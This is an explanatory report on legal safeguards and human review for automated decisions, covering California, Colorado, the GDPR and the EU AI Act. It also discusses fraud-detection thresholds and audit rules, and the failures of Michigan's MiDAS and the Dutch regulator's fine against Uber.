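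If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent body. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that this automatic review could make the insurers examine appeals more carefully. The other two programmes have no automatic outside review, but the three programmes also differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Automatic outside review would still be an inexpensive safeguard to copy.

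### Software that may grant but not refuse

California requires human review of adverse health insurance decisions before they take effect. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an insurer's software may approve treatment, but only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or modify it on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Without the word "modify", an insurer could count a partial denial, such as approving ten of 14 therapy sessions, as an approval. More than a quarter of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024 were partial.

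The rule makes sense because a wrongful approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a wrongful denial can damage a patient's health. Since insurers approve most requests, the rule also leaves most of the work to software. Several of the Dutch systems the Court of Audit examined worked the same way. The rule's main weakness is that the reviewer knows the software did not approve the request and may sign a denial without reading the file.

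A rule that lets software grant requests but not refuse them protects only the applicant. If a council has 50 flats and 200 applicants, the software can award all 50 flats in a second, and the other 150 people lose their chance although nobody has formally refused them. If software wrongly grants a gun licence, the victim may be a neighbour who had no part in the decision and no right to appeal. A wrongful grant can also harm the person who receives it. Utah's prescription system could only renew a prescription or refer the patient to a doctor, yet the main danger was that it would renew a drug the patient should have stopped taking.

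The grant-but-not-refuse rule is therefore safe for benefits that are not in short supply, if a mistake costs mainly money and the money can be recovered or the loss tolerated. An official would have to review the ranking before the council awarded any of the flats. Gun licence approvals need more attention than refusals. The UK's police rule also overlooks harm to other people, because a decision to drop a case has no adverse effect on the suspect, even if it harms the victim.

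### Safeguards in EU and UK law

Article 22(3) of the EU's GDPR requires a company that bases an automated decision on a contract or explicit consent to at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision instead, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

Article 22C of the UK GDPR extends the same minimum to every significant decision that software takes alone, and adds a duty to give people information about such decisions. *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, by the law firm Kennedys, finds the British safeguards similar in substance to the EU's but more explicit. These safeguards matter more in the UK because organisations there no longer need one of the three narrow legal bases to automate most decisions. The lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the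 new rules are not retroactive, so they apply only from 5 February 2026.

Neither article sets a deadline for the review or suspends the decision in the meantime. Neither expressly requires that the reviewer be able to reverse the decision, although a right to contest it would be worth little without that power. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, advises that human review be timely, meaningful and competent. UK ministers can also add requirements by regulation, including on how and when a company must act, if Parliament approves.

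British police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Unlike most people, a suspect in this position gets a review without asking, but may never hear about it and so can't offer evidence. The rule for the intelligence services is looser. It restricts a decision only if no person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, so even an unused opportunity is enough to avoid the restriction.

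### California and Colorado

The two US states that have gone furthest in regulating automated decisions disagree about how much a machine must contribute to a decision before their rules apply. Regulations from California's privacy regulator cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and health care. They took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. With some exceptions, a business must let people opt out or offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

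California's legislature also passed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", in 2026. It would prohibit employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. An employer that relies primarily on software would need to have a person verify the case, notify the worker and give access to data. Governor Newsom vetoed a similar bill in 2025. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written while SB 947 was awaiting his signature, gives 1 July 2027 as the start date if he signs it.

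Colorado's law applies from 1 January 2027 and covers software that materially influences a decision, even if a person makes it. If the outcome is adverse, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role. The person affected can then ask for meaningful human review, which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the software's output.

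| | California regulations | SB 947 | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the software | Replaces or substantially replaces a person | Sole or primary basis | More than a minor factor that affects the outcome |
| Decisions | Lending, housing, work, education, health care | Discipline and dismissal | Lending, housing, work, education, insurance, health care, essential public services |
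| Human review | An appeal is one alternative to an opt-out | Before the decision | After an adverse outcome, on request |
| Start | 1 January 2027 for automated decisions | 1 July 2027, if signed | 1 January 2027 |

Suppose a lender's software gives an applicant a low score, and a loan officer studies the file for half an hour before refusing the loan. The California regulations probably don't apply, because the officer made a real decision, but Colorado's law does if the score affected the result. Colorado's approach makes it harder for a company to avoid the rules by adding a reviewer, but it also requires a company that already reviews cases carefully before deciding them to offer another review afterward.

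How much influence counts as material is less clear. According to Byte Back (2026), Colorado's attorney general proposed two alternative tests in August. Under the first, one factor would be whether the decision-maker saw the primary evidence or only the software's output. The second would depend on whether the output played a significantly smaller role than other information. Byte Back expects companies to find it easier to stay outside the law's scope under the second test.

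Colorado's long list of exclusions includes fraud prevention, cybersecurity and controls on money laundering, so a bank that blocks a payment over suspected fraud need not offer the review. Most health care organisations and regulated medical devices are also exempt from the main duties. The law covers decisions about public benefits, but the state's Department of Law says it doesn't apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). The state encourages agencies to comply voluntarily. A claimant refused by a public agency may therefore have fewer rights under this law than someone refused by a bank.

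In Colorado, companies can also decline to provide human review when it is not "commercially reasonable". The rules the state adopted on 19 November 2026 direct companies to consider the potential harm, the cost and technical feasibility of review, and whether qualified staff are available. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that a company must support a decision not to provide review with specific evidence. The August draft would have presumed review to be reasonable where a person faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as housing.

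Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so people can't sue under it. The attorney general usually has to give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take about two days of staff time a week. New York City's experience with hiring software suggests that this level of enforcement won't uncover many violations.

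Enforcement may not start on time because Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the law in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the law, and the attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

### What makes review effective

A right to review does little for someone who doesn't know that software decided their case, as many job applicants in New York did not. Even people who know often don't appeal. The organisation can remove some of the obstacles at each stage:

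- **Notice.** The organisation tells the person about the decision, the role of the software and how to challenge it, in the same message as the refusal.
- **Reasons.** The message names the fact that decided the case. "Your recorded income of 2,150 euros exceeds the limit of 2,000" lets a claimant find the mistake, while "You do not meet our criteria" doesn't. Colorado's August draft would have rejected a generic reference to internal policies.
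- **Suspension.** If the decision takes away something the person already has, such as a benefit or a home, it doesn't take effect until the review is over.
- **Deadlines.** The organisation must answer within a fixed time, and if it doesn't, the person wins by default or the case goes to an outside body.
- **Power to reverse.** The reviewer can change the outcome and did not take part in the original decision. The August draft would also have protected reviewers from pressure by managers and barred them from using automated decision software to conduct the review.

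Suspension is the most expensive of these, because people with hopeless cases can appeal to gain time. A short deadline limits the cost. If an agency pays a benefit of 800 euros a month and decides appeals in two weeks, each failed appeal costs it about 370 euros in extra payments, some of which it may recover. If it takes six months, the cost is 4,800 euros. Suspension therefore gives the agency a financial reason to decide quickly, whereas without it the claimant bears the whole cost of the delay.

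Suspending a decision can't help a new applicant, who has no existing benefit to keep. An agency can make a provisional payment if the applicant would otherwise go without food or rent, but it can't provisionally admit someone to a country or give them a flat without creating new problems. If a refusal would do serious harm before anyone could reverse it, and the agency has no provisional remedy, an official should examine the case before the agency refuses.

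## Fraud detection

Banks approve or decline most card payments without a person reviewing them. They handle too many payments for staff to check, the shop expects an answer within seconds, and a mistake is often easy to undo, since the customer can confirm the purchase and try again. Fraud detection is therefore a standard example of a decision that software should make alone. Colorado's law on automated decisions excludes it, and the EU's AI Act treats it more leniently than credit scoring.

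Fraud detection is a difficult case for full automation. Fraud is rare, so even accurate software can block several honest customers for every fraudster it stops. A bank may learn only weeks later whether a payment was fraudulent, and criminals change their methods when the software starts to catch them. Fraud detection also covers very different decisions, from declining one purchase to cutting off someone's income for dishonesty.

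### From a score to an action

Fraud software compares a payment with the cardholder's earlier purchases and with known frauds, using details such as the amount, the place and the device. It gives more suspicious payments higher scores. The bank sets two thresholds. The software approves a payment that scores at or below the lower threshold, blocks one that scores at or above the upper threshold, and sends anything in between to an analyst.

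Suppose the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.9. A weekly shop at the usual supermarket might score 0.03 and go through. An online order for a 900-euro phone, with a new delivery address, might score 0.6, and an analyst could call the cardholder before the seller ships it. A payment on another continent an hour after one at home might score 0.97, and the software would block it. Customers queuing at a till can't wait for an analyst, so a bank may instead ask the cardholder to confirm a doubtful payment by phone.

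Sending transactions that score between the two thresholds to an analyst is a form of abstention. If the bank lowers the upper threshold, it stops more fraud but also blocks more honest customers. If it moves the two thresholds further apart, its analysts have more work.

### Why most blocked payments can be legitimate

Suppose 1,000 out of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, and the software blocks 80% of those and 0.5% of the legitimate payments. For simplicity, assume it approves the rest.

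| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 800 | 4,995 | 5,795 |
| Approved | 200 | 994,005 | 994,205 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

About 86% of the blocked payments are legitimate (4,995 of 5,795). The software blocks only one in 200 legitimate payments, but legitimate payments are so common that it blocks about six of them for every fraud it catches.

The share of blocked payments that are legitimate depends heavily on how common fraud is. One widely used research dataset contains 284,807 European card payments from two days, of which 492, or about one in 580, were fraudulent. With the same detection rates, 78% of the blocked payments would be legitimate. In a dataset of 590,540 online payments released for a data science competition, 3.5% were fraudulent, so only 15% of the blocked payments would be legitimate. Neither dataset necessarily reflects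 the payments a typical bank handles.

A bank may have good reason to block payments even when most of the blocks are mistakes. If each fraud costs 100 euros, blocking the 800 frauds saves 80,000 euros. That is about 16 euros for each of the 4,995 mistakes, so blocking is worthwhile if a wrongly blocked payment does less than 16 euros' worth of harm on average. That is plausible if the customer can clear up the matter in a minute, but not if the bank freezes the customer's account for a month.

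If the bank wanted to catch 800 frauds while keeping mistakes to no more than 5% of its blocks, it could block only 42 legitimate payments, or about one in every 24,000.

### Separating the score from the authority to act

Most research on fraud software measures how well it tells fraudulent payments from legitimate ones. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, a preprint from Tongji University in Shanghai, Deng (2026) asks when a bank has enough evidence to let the software act on its scores. Under Deng's framework, the bank may let the software approve a group of low-scoring payments only while recent checks show that few frauds get through.

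Ordinary records are poor evidence for this because the bank's decisions determine what it finds out. If it blocks a payment, it may never learn whether the cardholder made it. If analysts investigate only suspicious payments, they learn little about frauds with low scores. Deng's solution is random audits, in which an analyst checks each payment with the same known probability, such as 10%. Auditing a payment that an analyst would have examined anyway creates no extra work, but auditing one that the software would have handled alone uses some of the time that automation saves.

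Banks often learn late whether a transaction was actually fraudulent, which researchers call its label. A bank can use only the labels it already has, so its evidence always comes from past transactions.

For each possible threshold, the bank may automate the action if

*U* + *L*·*a* ≤ *α*

Here *α* is the highest error rate the bank accepts for that action, and *U* is an upper bound on the error rate in the audits, like the one an independent auditor calculates from a sample. *L* is the most the bank thinks the error rate could rise in a day, and *a* is the average age of the audits in days. The product *L*·*a* allows for change since the audits, so older evidence counts for less.

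The bank then uses the highest approval threshold and the lowest blocking threshold that pass. If no threshold passes for an action, the software may not take that action, and the payments go to analysts.

In one online payments example, analysts audited 6,643 low-scoring payments and found 85 frauds, or 1.3%. The upper bound on the fraud rate was well above that, at 1.906%, because the rule tests many thresholds on many dates and must allow for samples that contain unusually little fraud by chance. The bound was still below the 2% limit, and the allowance for change was zero, so the rule permitted automatic approval. That day the software approved 2,777 payments, sent 490 to analysts and blocked none. Analysts also audited 308 of the approved payments, which brought their workload to 798 out of 3,267. Of the approved payments, 41, or about 1.5%, were later found to be fraudulent.

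The audits in this example were 15.21 days old on average. If the bank had thought the fraud rate could rise by 0.01 percentage points a day, the allowance would have been 0.15 points and the total about 2.06%. Under the rule, the bank could not then have approved this group automatically, even though the software and its scores were the same.

### Why past audits can't guarantee current safety

Deng proves that a bank can't avoid making some assumption about change. Suppose analysts have checked every low-scoring payment up to last week and found no fraud. This morning's payments have no labels yet, and two possibilities fit everything the bank knows:

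- This morning's low-scoring payments are all legitimate.
- Criminals have found a way to get low scores, and this morning's low-scoring payments are all fraudulent.

A bank's data may be the same whether a set of new payments is entirely legitimate or entirely fraudulent. Any rule that relies on those data must then give the same answer in both cases. If the rule approves the payments, its error rate is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second, so the bank can't guarantee a maximum below 100% without assuming something about how quickly fraud can change. More audits or a better model won't solve this, because both still rely on past data.

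The proof uses extreme cases, and a bank may have good reasons to think that fraud won't go from 0% to 100% overnight. But the bank still has to choose a value for *L* and defend it. Watching the scores isn't enough, since fraud can become more common among payments whose scores look the same as before. Deng also tried to estimate a useful value from the earlier part of each dataset, but there were too few audits.

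In a simulation, when the risk had risen but the bank allowed for no change, the rule permitted unsafe automation in up to 99.96% of trials. Allowing for half of the possible change reduced this to 61%, and allowing for all of it reduced it to 4%. When the allowance was 50% too high, the rule almost never permitted unsafe automation, but it permitted safe automation in only about 1% of trials, compared with 30% when the allowance was correct.

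### Results on payment data

Deng tested the framework on online payments (IEEE-CIS), European card payments (ULB-Worldline) and Bitcoin transactions labelled as lawful or illicit (Elliptic++). The percentages add up to more than 100 because human review includes random audits of payments that the software handled.

| Dataset | Automated, assuming no change | Human review, assuming no change | Automated, with an allowance for change |
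|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 84.4% | 24.1% | 5.4% |
| European card payments | 67.4% | 46.0% | 5.4% |
| Bitcoin transactions | 81.3% | 43.1% | 59.5% |

The last column assumes that the error rate could rise by 2.5% of the bank's limit in each period. A period is a day for the online payments, an hour for the card payments and one time step for the Bitcoin transactions, so the rows aren't directly comparable. When the assumed rise was 10% of the limit, the rule permitted no automation on any of the three datasets.

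The figures for no change are probably too optimistic for real banks. The public datasets contain no random audits, so Deng simulated them and assumed that labels arrived after three periods, which is three hours for the card payments. In a test with 10% of the payments audited, a delay of seven hours reduced how often the rule permitted automation from 25% to 3%, and a dispute with a bank can take weeks. The card data also cover only two days, and the automated share of those payments ranged from 33% to 96%, depending on which ones the simulated audits randomly picked.

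In a test on online payments, total human work was lowest when analysts audited 10% of them. At 5%, the audits produced too little evidence, so more payments stayed with analysts. At 30%, the extra audits took more time than the extra automation saved.

Deng's rule permitted automatic blocking only on the Bitcoin data. On both sets of ordinary payments, it permitted automatic approval but never automatic blocking, with a limit of 5% on the share of blocked payments that were legitimate. Evidence for automatic approval therefore shouldn't be treated as evidence for automatic blocking. The results don't show that banks should stop blocking payments, since a bank could reasonably accept many more mistakes if each did little harm, as the example with 16 euros suggests.

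The rule also counts each fraud equally, whatever its size. Among automatically approved card payments, fraud's share of the total value was about three times its share of the number of payments. A bank could therefore meet its limit and still lose more money than it expected.

### Blocking a payment and judging a person

Blocking a payment requires only a suspicion that something is wrong. The software doesn't have to establish who is responsible, and the cardholder may be the victim. If the cardholder confirms the purchase, the payment can go through.

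A finding of fraud normally requires evidence that the person meant to deceive, which records seldom show. A claimant who enters the wrong income on a form may be lying or may have misread the question, and the number is the same in both cases. A fraud finding can also last for years and affect other decisions about the person.

A bank may use the same fraud score to block a payment, freeze the account after a third suspicious payment, close it, and report the customer to a register that other banks consult. If the bank in the illustrative example closed the account behind every blocked payment, and each payment came from a different customer, 4,995 honest people would lose their accounts. The software's errors would do far more harm even though it would be no less accurate.

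An account freeze lies somewhere between the two. If the customer can lift it within minutes by proving their identity, it resembles a blocked payment. If it lasts for weeks and nobody answers the customer's calls, it can stop them from paying rent, even though the bank hasn't accused them of anything.

### The fraud exception in the EU AI Act

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 5(b) includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". Recital 58 explains that credit scores determine people's access to money, housing, electricity and telecommunications, and can perpetuate discrimination. Under the same recital, fraud detection that EU law provides for is not considered high-risk.

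The legislature probably thought that checking a payment affects people less than refusing them credit. EU payment rules also require banks to monitor transactions for fraud, so treating software that helps them comply as especially dangerous would be awkward. But the recital is narrower than the annex, because it mentions only systems provided for by EU law. The annex therefore covers a bank that goes well beyond the required monitoring more clearly than the recital does.

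The exception doesn't cover all software that looks for fraud. Point 5(a), on public benefits, has no such exception. The European Commission classifies as high-risk, for example, a scoring system that helps an authority assess people's eligibility for unemployment benefits partly by predicting how likely they are to commit fraud. Discussing the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the law firm William Fry notes in *High risk AI in financial services* that software for pricing life and health insurance stays high-risk even if it can also detect fraud, unless the fraud detection is really a separate system.

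The AI Act's exception for fraud detection does not displace Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies separately. The National Law Review lists fraud detection and the refusal of payment options among the uses that Article 22 may cover. A recital to the GDPR names fraud monitoring as a purpose for which a law may authorise automated decisions, which would be unnecessary if fraud detection were entirely outside Article 22. One declined purchase will rarely affect someone seriously enough to fall under the article, but losing an account or a livelihood can.

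### How Michigan's MiDAS accused people of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013. Carr (2024) explains in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that the state's auditor had found it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency wanted software that would find fraud and recover the money.

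The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* describes how the fully automated process worked:

1. The software compared claimants' statements with the wages that employers reported, and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire.
3. If the claimant didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days on paper, it recorded intentional fraud. Certain answers had the same result, even if the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional.
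4. It sent notices that ended any current benefits and demanded repayment, plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
5. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from their wages.

The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system followed decision rules that the agency had supplied, and none of those rules could establish whether a claimant had meant to deceive.

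One woman had stopped claiming benefits in 2013 and didn't answer a questionnaire that the agency posted to her online account the following year. The agency demanded $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380. She later admitted deleting some of its emails and not reading its letters, but leaving letters unread isn't evidence of fraud.

Staff took part in some cases, though the records make it hard to tell how much. In another plaintiff's case, the system recorded "batch" beside the main steps, meaning the software had taken them. The steps happened within seconds of each other, late in the evening or after midnight. An agency witness nevertheless said that an examiner had made the decision.

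A consulting firm, CSG, had recommended that examiners review the software's proposed decisions. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, which would have made agreeing easier than objecting. CSG also recommended reducing the number of answers on the form that led to a finding of no fraud, and warning claimants that they had to reply, but the agency's new form left out that warning.

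### How often MiDAS was wrong

MiDAS is best known for an error rate of 93%, which comes from Michigan's first review. *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (Michigan Building Trades, 2017) reports that 20,965 of the 22,427 cases in that review were not fraud. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) describes a fuller review of 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed.

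| How the agency originally decided | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 85% and 93% figures are shares of MiDAS's accusations, not of honest claimants, just as the 86% in the card example is a share of blocked payments. The state also said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. MiDAS was therefore better at finding overpayments than fraud, but the agency punished people as if it had proved both.

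The lower figure for cases with an investigator fits the view that human review helps. But the agency didn't assign cases at random, so investigators may have received a different mix of cases. Staff could also apply the same decision rules as the software. The state's own review still overturned nearly half of the findings that involved an investigator.

In its interim report on cases with staff involvement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency attributed 72% of the reversals to wages it had averaged over a whole quarter. Robodebt later averaged annual earnings in much the same way. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the agency's quarterly averaging. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press also suggest that the software often lacked information it needed because data had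 not been imported properly, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

Carr reports that many of the people who sued had money taken from their wages or lost their homes. A refund of the original sum could not repair the harm.

### Lawsuits over MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015. The settlement of a federal lawsuit, which the agency announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), made the new practice binding. The state also agreed to suspend collection of debts from the automated findings and to review the old findings. Michigan later passed a law that prohibits fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

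Claimants also sued in the state courts in 2015, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court let the case continue, but only for people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015. In July 2022 it ruled four to three that they could seek damages for a violation of the state constitution (Detroit Free Press, *Thousands of unemployed in Michigan wrongly accused of fraud can seek cash*, 2022). The State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement that October, and a court approved it in January 2024. Only about 3,000 people were eligible, a small fraction of those MiDAS had wrongly accused.

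The officials who supervised the system avoided personal liability. A federal appeals court held in 2023 that the plaintiffs had not shown that the system's procedures violated any clearly established law (Justia, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023). US officials are generally liable for damages only if the law was already clear when they acted, so the ruling doesn't mean that the procedures were lawful.

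### Uber's suspended drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customers gave the drivers low ratings. According to the authority, the software permanently deactivated the accounts of drivers whose ratings stayed low. The authority found that these decisions breached the ban on fully automated decision-making and that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about them, as summarised in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

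The case began in France, where a human rights organisation complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The French regulator, CNIL, worked with its Dutch counterpart, which took the lead because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) cites the "complete absence of human intervention" and notes that drivers with blocked accounts could no longer earn money through Uber. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) quotes Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, as saying the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". She was asking for prior review, so a chance to complain afterwards would not have satisfied her.

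Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that the suspected frauds included unnecessary detours and accepting trips with no intention of completing them. Uber disputes some of the facts, saying that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that a person reviewed any permanent deactivation in such cases. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations over low ratings, and said it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. According to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), the company says it ended the temporary fraud suspensions in 2021 and the deactivations over ratings in 2022.

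If Uber is right about the permanent deactivations, the authority still has a case, though a weaker one. Uber reportedly defends the fraud suspensions on the grounds that they were short, not that a person decided on them. The case then depends on whether a short loss of income affects a driver seriously enough for Article 22 to apply. An hour's suspension might not, but a week's could cost a full-time driver a quarter of a month's income. The figure of 126 drivers doesn't settle this, because it covers only deactivations over ratings in one year.

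Uber has appealed, and no court had made a final decision when the European Data Protection Board published its summary on 8 October 2026. *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), an article by the law firm Mills & Reeve dated 4 November, doesn't report an outcome either. It notes that Uber's process would not necessarily have been lawful under the UK's looser rules, which still require safeguards.

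### The four criteria applied

The table compares an ordinary card payment with MiDAS and with Uber's suspensions, taking the Dutch authority's findings as correct.

| Criterion | Card payment | MiDAS | Uber's suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow system | Mostly, but conditions change | No, because fraud depends on intent | Partly for detours, hardly for ratings |
| Legal authorisation | Seldom needed for a single payment | Not for penalties without evidence of intent | No valid exception to the ban |
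| Independent audit | Feasible, if outsiders check the bank's samples | Outside scrutiny came too late | Regulators acted after a complaint |
| Human review of rights determinations | Needed if the bank freezes or closes an account | Missing in the automated cases | Missing |

All three systems had a fixed set of actions, but not all of them were narrow. A bank can usually find out later whether the cardholder made a payment. MiDAS could detect a discrepancy in wages but couldn't test whether someone had lied. Uber could compare a driver's route with the shortest one, but a driver may take a longer route to avoid a closed road. A customer's rating is an opinion, so there is no correct rating to compare it with.

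Legal authority also depends on what the software decides. EU law lets banks decline suspicious payments, and a single refusal seldom needs an exception under Article 22. A bank that freezes accounts automatically may need an exception if the freeze seriously affects customers. Michigan's penalties were for intentional misrepresentation, so general permission to use computers would not have let the agency punish people without evidence of intent.

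An independent audit would have exposed MiDAS quickly. If 85% of its automated findings were wrong, an auditor who examined three at random would have had a 99.7% chance of finding at least one error. Auditing a bank's system is harder because errors are rarer and the labels arrive late. Deng's random audits could supply the data, but an outside auditor would have to check that the bank chose the payments at random, counted the frauds correctly and could justify its assumption about change.

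A person should review a decision before it takes effect if it labels someone a fraud, takes away their income or closes their only bank account. The software can often take a smaller step in the meantime. Uber could have withheld the extra fare for a suspicious detour while the driver kept working, and Michigan could have asked for weekly payslips before it stopped anyone's benefits. A bank can block a suspicious payment and leave the rest of the account open until an analyst has spoken to the customer.
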